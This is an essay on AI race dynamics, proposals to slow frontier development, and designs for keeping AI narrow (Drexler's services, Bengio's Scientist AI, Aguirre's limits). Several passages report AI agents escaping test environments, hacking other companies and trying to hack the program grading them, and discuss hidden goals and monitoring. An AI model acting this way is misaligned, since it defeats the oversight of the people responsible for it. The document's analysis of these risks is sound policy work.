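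Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't go above that level without losing the race. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

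Extra teams make a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams also increases the danger when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams can probably win without skimping on safety.

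Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the risk is 50% if the teams know nothing about either team's capabilities and 67% if they know both teams' capabilities. Public benchmarks, which show every laboratory how close its rivals are, may therefore increase the danger.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that there is a single winner and that precautions always reduce speed, so they are not forecasts. Amodei in effect disputes the second assumption, because a company that attracts better staff by being careful regains some of the lost speed. But he also writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in the model a small lead is the dangerous case.

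### Grace's reply

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace objected that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down with hardly any discussion. She listed valuable technologies that people had restricted or left alone, including human cloning, geoengineering and some uses of nuclear power. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Several countries have almost entirely refrained from genetically modifying humans, without any explicit agreement between them.

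She also questioned whether an AI race has the same structure as an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A laboratory gains nothing by winning if its machine kills everyone. Suppose a laboratory values its own safe win at 100, a rival's safe win at 60 and a disaster at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win and the risk of disaster is 50%, so racing is worth 40 to each. If one holds back and the rival then takes enough care to reduce the risk to 10%, holding back is worth 54, so it is the better choice even though the rival wins. But if the rival remains just as reckless, holding back is worth only 30.

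Much therefore depends on whether a rival would take more care once competitive pressure eased, and on whether it was racing at all. Participants at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). China was focusing more on spreading AI through existing industries. This weakens the claim that China would certainly build AGI first if American companies slowed down, although Chinese priorities could change once AGI looked close.

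Grace's examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence that people would restrain AI, since few of the other technologies could have made their developers as much money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory stopped. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, but the companies continued their work.

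### The July letter

In 2026 people inside AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

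A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number later reached 1,386.

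The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This made it easier for people who disagreed about the present danger to sign. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, writing that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

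The signatories asked a government to act because, they said, every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Shane Legg, Sutskever and Amodei also signed. Legg, who had once watched other researchers walk away when he mentioned AGI, was now asking for a way to control how fast it arrived. However, most of the signatories went on working at companies that were pursuing AGI.

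In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to work together and said that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposals

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

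He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that mattered. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thus gave a use for the extra time, which advocates of delay often leave out. Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, a delay is useful if safety research continues while work on capabilities slows.

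In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

In November Amodei proposed a US law with five main parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei still opposed a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful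 AI first and because the benefits were so large. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gave him a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously.

### How much time the measures would buy

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, when a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models.

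Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The effect is this small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on the models they already have, then use what they learn when training starts. Lifland thought the model behind his figure somewhat underestimated the delay.

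Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) studied a different measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power used to improve capabilities. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

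| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
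| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year, to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait gains far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. All these figures come from one group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days.

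Some critics therefore want much more. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he raised the slower speed to 85 after reading the November essay.

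### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He preferred to rely on product liability, under which a company would pay for the harm it caused but would not need approval in advance.

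Rules can protect large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

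Several parts of Amodei's plan are evidence against the charge that it favours incumbents. It would let the government block Anthropic's own models, leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. The plan may still favour incumbents, but lawmakers can deal with that by exempting smaller developers and not letting the large companies write the detailed rules.

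Sacks's alternative has a larger problem. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, and its rivals may overtake it. Liability works well for damage that a company can afford to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no functioning courts.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, led a group in publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks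 (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

The signatories agreed about Anthropic but not about what should happen instead. They included Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for arguing that AI should advance faster. Soares thinks nobody should build superintelligence, whereas an accelerationist is more likely to object to safety rhetoric and regulation, so their agreement is poor evidence for any particular policy. The accusation that Anthropic races towards something it fears is largely accurate, and Amodei doesn't really deny it. He argues that the others would race anyway and would be less careful without Anthropic's example.

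That defence depends on whether a careful company can tell when its own systems are dangerous. The independent evaluators in Amodei's plan could help, because they would examine how a model was trained as well as the finished model. Amodei suggested METR, which evaluates AI models, as one candidate, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

However, evaluators who rely on the same flawed tests as the company's own staff will probably miss the same faults. If so, 5% may be too low an estimate of each laboratory's chance of misjudgement. At 10%, the chance that at least one of ten laboratories goes ahead with a dangerous project rises from 40% to 65%.

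## 2016–2026: proposals to keep AI narrow on purpose

Amodei's plan would slow companies' progress toward general AI. Other researchers want companies to build systems designed without some human abilities instead, especially the ability to pursue goals independently. They think these systems could still give people most of the benefits of advanced AI.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, quotes this proposal to argue against it. "Tool AI" has come to mean any AI whose makers limit its scope or autonomy so that people still set the goals and make the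 decisions.

### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the first detailed design for keeping AI narrow between 2016 and 2018. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops, instead of the single self-improving agent that most writers on superintelligence had imagined. Together the services could do anything an AGI could, so he called them Comprehensive AI Services.

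Drexler's main example is translation. A program that translates a paper about volcanoes may need a lot of geological knowledge, and a superhuman translator might have more than any geologist. But its task ends with the last sentence, and its developers train it only to translate well and efficiently. Acquiring more computers or preventing people from switching it off would not help it do that. Drexler concluded that a system can have very broad knowledge without broad goals.

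Other services would build new ones. Suppose a port wants a program to schedule its cranes. One service turns the request into a specification and sends the port questions about anything unclear. Others propose designs, look for faults in them, test the chosen design and monitor it in use. The finished scheduler contains none of these services, so it can't redesign itself, and the port runs the same version it tested. If such services also automated AI research, the whole collection could improve quickly without any program rewriting itself.

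The design permits superhuman skill at any task, and it permits agents whose tasks are bounded. It excludes a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, though only as a recommendation. Drexler hoped that developers would adopt voluntary guidelines based on what good engineers already do, such as testing before release and building systems from separate parts. He thought they would have little reason to refuse, because an AGI agent would be harder to build and would offer nothing that services could not.

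This is the weakest part of the proposal, and Drexler partly conceded this. He expected so many people to want to build AGI that somebody would do it "unless actively prevented", and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's alternative depends less on developers' restraint. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to escape human control. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and its only action would be to state how probable an answer is. It would be narrow only in what it does, since it could know about every subject.

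The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

weight is proportional to 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor favours short theories, much as Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments. The second favours theories that fit the evidence.

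Suppose a hospital wants to know whether two drugs are safe together. A 10-bit theory in which they do not interact fits the data as well as a 13-bit theory in which the combination damages the liver. The shorter theory is three bits shorter, so it gets 2^3 = 8 times the weight, which makes the probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that the shorter theory predicts no harm and the longer one a 90% chance of harm. The overall risk is then 1/9 × 90%, or 10%, but a system that used only the more probable theory would classify the drugs as safe.

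Calculations like this would let the Scientist AI act as a guardrail for other AI systems. If the hospital tolerated a risk of at most 1%, the guardrail would block an agent's proposal to give the two drugs. Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system to choose informative experiments and to investigate whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

They propose several precautions against hidden goals. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next. It would treat "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" as an observation and "the bridge is safe" as one possible explanation for it, so that it would not simply repeat what people say. Some predictions can make themselves true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The system would also give less weight to longer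 theories. A hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024.

This last argument is about the ideal calculation, which a real neural network can only approximate. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on small, specialised problems. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method would fall short in theory and practice, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

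In July 2026 LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, announced a mathematical framework for showing that such a predictor would be safe (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). This kind of proof can show that any system meeting certain conditions is safe, but someone still has to train a large system that meets them.

Even a safe design could be misused. A user could turn the Scientist AI from a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. A second copy of the system could screen the questions, but Bengio and colleagues write that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties to support them.

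### Aguirre's legal limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, has proposed such laws. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these can be useful and manageable. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for a question. The rules would be stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three. According to the proposal's website, nobody should build a system that is strong in all three until people can guarantee that it is secure.

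Governments would enforce this partly by tracking how much computing power AI developers use and setting hard limits on it through both law and hardware. Aguirre suggests a maximum of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The training limit is about 3,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and a data centre working at the maximum speed would take nearly four months to reach it. Such limits are easier to enforce than most rules about software, because large models need many thousands of advanced chips and very few companies can make them.

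Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would also face strict liability, so injured people would not have to prove that a company had been careless. A company could reduce its legal risk by leaving out autonomy its product did not need. The limits on computing power, rather than liability, would be the main safeguard against catastrophes.

These limits measure computing power, which is only a rough guide to ability. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after three years a run of 10^27 operations would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold ability constant. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre discussed whether reasoning models, which do much of their computing while they answer, undermine the scheme. The limit on speed helps with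 these models, although developers could still get round it by running a model on a problem for longer.

Keep The Future Human proposes limits that would keep AI's general ability at roughly human level, and people could later decide to go further. The proposal would need international cooperation, though the website suggests it would need less than one might think. A government that expected its rivals to cheat would still have reason to race.

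### AlphaFold

The appeal of proposals to keep AI narrow depends largely on how useful narrow AI is. Supporters' favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* the next year that its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those scientists had catalogued,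 and in 2024 Jumper and Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker.

AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted shape, so scientists can see which parts to treat with caution. When DeepMind first ran it on nearly all human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had a confident prediction.

AlphaFold shows that a system can greatly help science without pursuing goals in the world. It is weaker evidence that society could do without efforts to build general AI, since the company that built it had set out to build AGI, and the program relied on attention, the central mechanism in language models.

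### The Swedish mammography trial

Medicine provides a more rigorous test. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with a system in which an AI program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores. The radiologists still decided which women to call back.

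They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, and the program cut their reading by 44% (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no increase in false alarms. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant, and chance alone would often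 produce a gap that size. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but it has not yet shown that the program saves lives.

Both successes come from tasks whose answers people can check. A laboratory can determine a protein's shape, and a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Narrow AI is harder to build for jobs such as running a small business, where the tasks change daily and nobody can be certain which decisions were right.

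### The pressure on tools to become agents

Branwen argues that Tool AI will not last because agents will outcompete it. Suppose a program takes one second to find a profitable trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better program needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. Human approval therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the program gets faster.

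The person may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people played with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It would need about a thousand tests at randomly chosen temperatures, but only ten if it could choose each temperature itself, starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time. Similarly, AlphaGo learned from human games but became superhuman by playing new ones against itself.

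Developers may get agents even if they don't want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

Proponents of narrow AI have different answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI doesn't need lasting goals to choose a good experiment. A Scientist AI could estimate how much each test would reduce its uncertainty, and people could run the best one. This would work well for the alloy, but it would be far too slow for learning Go over millions of games, unless the games were played in a simulation separate from the outside world.

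Drexler accepts that AI will make decisions that need great speed, such as how to steer a car. He thinks people will keep making strategic decisions, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and leaders have time to evaluate advice. Aguirre proposes laws that would discourage autonomy by making it expensive.

Events so far support Branwen's view. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, a free program called Auto-GPT was feeding the model's answers back to it so that it could work towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues observed that by 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. Drexler probably underestimated the demand for general agents, although many of the agents that companies sell do bounded jobs, such as repairing a program, which his design allows. Aguirre's answer seems the strongest of the three because it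 does not depend on the pressure going away.

### The cost of separate systems and the risk of joining them

Narrow AI can also take a lot of work to build. In the earlier example of Nilsson's 1,500 jobs, separate programs took 30,000 person-years and one educable system took 6,500. Drexler replies that AI services will do most of the building. If they cut the work on each program from 20 person-years to two, all 1,500 programs would take 3,000 person-years, less than half as much as the educable system.

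However, this overlooks how hard it would be to create the services that write the programs. Writing programs for 1,500 jobs would require understanding all of them, so somebody would first have to create something very like general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, in which a general Scientist AI generates the training data for small specialised systems, but this also requires building a general system first. A company that already has a general model may also prefer to use it for the next task, even if a specialised program would do the job better.

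Drexler accepts that his services would together amount to a general system, and writes that the "C" in his acronym, CAIS, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He argues that a collection can be general without behaving like one agent, much as a city can supply almost anything its residents need without anyone planning the whole of it. People could also inspect what passes between the services, replace any one of them, and have independent ones criticise each other's work.

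However, somebody can easily give the collection of services a goal. If a company connects a planning service to others that write programs, send e-mails and spend money, and tells the planner to increase profits, the combination will act as an agent for as long as it runs. Its separate parts make it easier to monitor than a single large network, but only if the company keeps the checks in place when they slow the work. Even without such a planner, the services might interact in ways nobody intended, and Drexler says that how to prevent this needs further study.

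### Misuse of narrow systems

People can still use a narrow AI system to do harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed one setting in their software so that it rewarded molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of penalising them. The program had no general intelligence and no goals beyond its scoring rule, but in less than six hours it designed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic. The team did not make any of the molecules.

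None of the three proposals is presented as a solution to misuse. Drexler warns that AI services could empower criminals, threaten privacy and make products more addictive. Bengio and colleagues expect people to ask a Scientist AI for help with biological weapons and propaganda, and want guardrails and laws to stop them. Keeping AI narrow mainly addresses the danger that people will lose control of a system, so governments would still have to deal with people who misuse one. A ban on general AI could even distract them from that work, since Aguirre's limits on computing power wouldn't affect a toxin-design program, which would need far less than they allow.

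### The Statement on Superintelligence

The distinction between tools and more dangerous systems reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when Aguirre's institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a ban mentioned earlier. The ban would end only when there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) reproduces the introductory paragraph, which begins with praise for the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then turns to the companies that aim at superintelligence.

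The signatories had little else in common. They included Bengio and Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, also lists Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; former Irish president Mary Robinson; and five Nobel laureates. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

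A statement can attract such broad support more easily when it leaves out the details. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that this one was too vague to turn into policy. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, how governments would measure public support, or how they would detect a secret project. Its proposed ban is also narrower than the one in Aguirre's essay, because a machine could match most people at most tasks, and so count as AGI, without being superintelligent.

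Aguirre's limits on computing power partly address Ball's objection, because governments can measure computing power. The demand for scientific consensus is harder to defend. Researchers may need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe, in which case the temporary ban could become permanent. Supporters can reply that builders should have to prove their systems are safe, as companies must before selling a new drug. But a drug company can first test its product on a few volunteers, and it is unclear how a superintelligence could be tested on a similarly small scale.

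## 2025–2026: researchers' doubts about direct pursuit and what general models then did

Public statements attract people who already agree with them, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Surveys are a better guide, though an imperfect one. The survey that asked most directly about pursuing AGI came from AAAI, the society Nilsson once led.

### The AAAI panel and its survey

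In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write it, including Brooks, Horvitz and Russell. Others helped with single chapters, including Bengio, who worked on the one about AGI. The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, and just over half were in North America.

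O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and 23% chose direct pursuit. The question about priorities bears more closely on whether anyone should aim at general AI than the question about scaling, which concerns the feasibility of one route.

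The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the doubt to language models, but the survey question covered every current approach. It did not cover approaches not yet invented, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a decade. Many researchers probably doubted current approaches but still expected AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, from the summer of 2024, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed.

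The answers to AAAI's questions about reasoning suggest what respondents thought was missing. About 62% of those who answered estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic like those in GPS and MYCIN. According to TechSpot, Russell told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling were misplaced.

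The 475 respondents chose which topics to comment on. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31%, or about 147, answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people, and the sampling error is about seven percentage points or less. Self-selection is a bigger problem, and the panel warned about it for the questions on robots. People who volunteer to answer questions about AGI are probably either keener on it or more annoyed by it than their colleagues, and nobody knows which group was larger. The many academics among the respondents also had less money at stake than company researchers, but less experience with the largest models.

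### A forced choice

The 77% figure is harder to interpret, because the two options do not exclude each other. A researcher at Anthropic could sincerely choose an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and still work on a system meant to become AGI.

Answers to another survey question, about halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems, show that many respondents did want both. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. If the same people answered both questions, more than a quarter of them must have put risk and benefit first without backing a workable halt. The survey is good evidence that few researchers put AGI above every other goal, but weak evidence that they want others to stop pursuing it.

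The panel also said the field had learned to avoid speculating about the future. This caution is understandable after Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions of 1958, and it supports part of Nilsson's complaint, since people who avoid speculating about general AI will rarely propose to build it. But researchers who remember failed predictions may also be better at judging new ones.

Researchers' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible seem to affect what they worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the related problem of alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as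 quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not by itself make people cautious.

### Six traps

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad goal for the field, even if it is feasible. They describe six "traps" that already make it hard to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

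Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the Illusion of Consensus, in which people believe they agree because they use the same word for different goals. OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But the researchers cite reports that, under an agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

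"Supercharging Bad Science" is the trap of testing vague ideas with vague experiments. If nobody has said what would count as failure, almost any result can look like progress. One group built a model that could link objects in a picture with the wider scene, and presented this as evidence of "imagination". Researchers may also run an experiment without a hypothesis and later write it up as though they had set out to test one.

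Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about what society wants as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, because deciding which abilities count as intelligent depends partly on which abilities people value. A Goal Lottery, named after Hooker's hardware lottery, occurs when a goal wins through luck or money. For example, chasing the top score on a popular benchmark earns researchers attention and funding even when the score is a poor predictor of how a system will perform in use.

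Generality Debt is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. A company that says its model can do anything can put off deciding what the model is for, who will use it and how to test it. Finally, Normalized Exclusion leaves most people out of the choice of goals. Those left out include experts in other disciplines and researchers who cannot afford enormous computers.

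Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field choose specific goals, pursue many at once, and let more kinds of people help set them.

### How well the objections hold up

There is no consensus on what AGI means. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* quotes the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev: "The problem is that we don't know what we want." The choice of definition also affects which systems count as AGI. The profit definition would exclude a machine that did everyone's work for free, but it could include a program that only sold advertising if the program made enough money.

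It is less clear that this vagueness has held back research. DeepMind's founders had the vague goal of solving intelligence, but they measured their first program by its score at Pong. OpenAI's scaling laws predicted a model's loss, a number that any laboratory could check. Webmind had an equally vague goal and no such measure. A vague goal seems to do the most harm when researchers have nothing precise to measure while they pursue it.

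The charge of bad science is more serious, but the paper does not show that research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. Its examples include leaked test questions, exaggerated claims and benchmarks that do not reflect real use, but narrow research has all of these problems too. Showing that talk of AGI makes them worse would require comparing papers that aim at AGI with similar papers that don't. One of the paper's own historical examples suggests the opposite. It attributes the long neglect of deep learning to a kind of goal lottery, but during that time industry put its money into expert systems, which were narrow.

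The best reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that researchers can improve the definition instead of dropping the goal. They discuss this reply and admit that they cannot rule it out. The scheme by Morris and colleagues already avoids some of the confusion by rating performance separately from generality. So does the test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which compares AI with a well-educated adult and breaks general intelligence into abilities that psychologists measure in people. *Continual Learning* reports that the test showed practically no progress on storing long-term memories. That result gives researchers a specific problem to work on, much as Brooks's list of children's abilities did.

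Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the term "AGI" has so many associations that even careful definitions will feed hype. They also think a single grand goal conflicts with having many specific ones. If the field must have an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But this is even less specific than AGI, so it fails their own first recommendation. In their defense, people know how to test whether a product helps its users, as the Swedish mammography trial did, but such a test applies only to a product that already exists and gives little guidance about what to build next.

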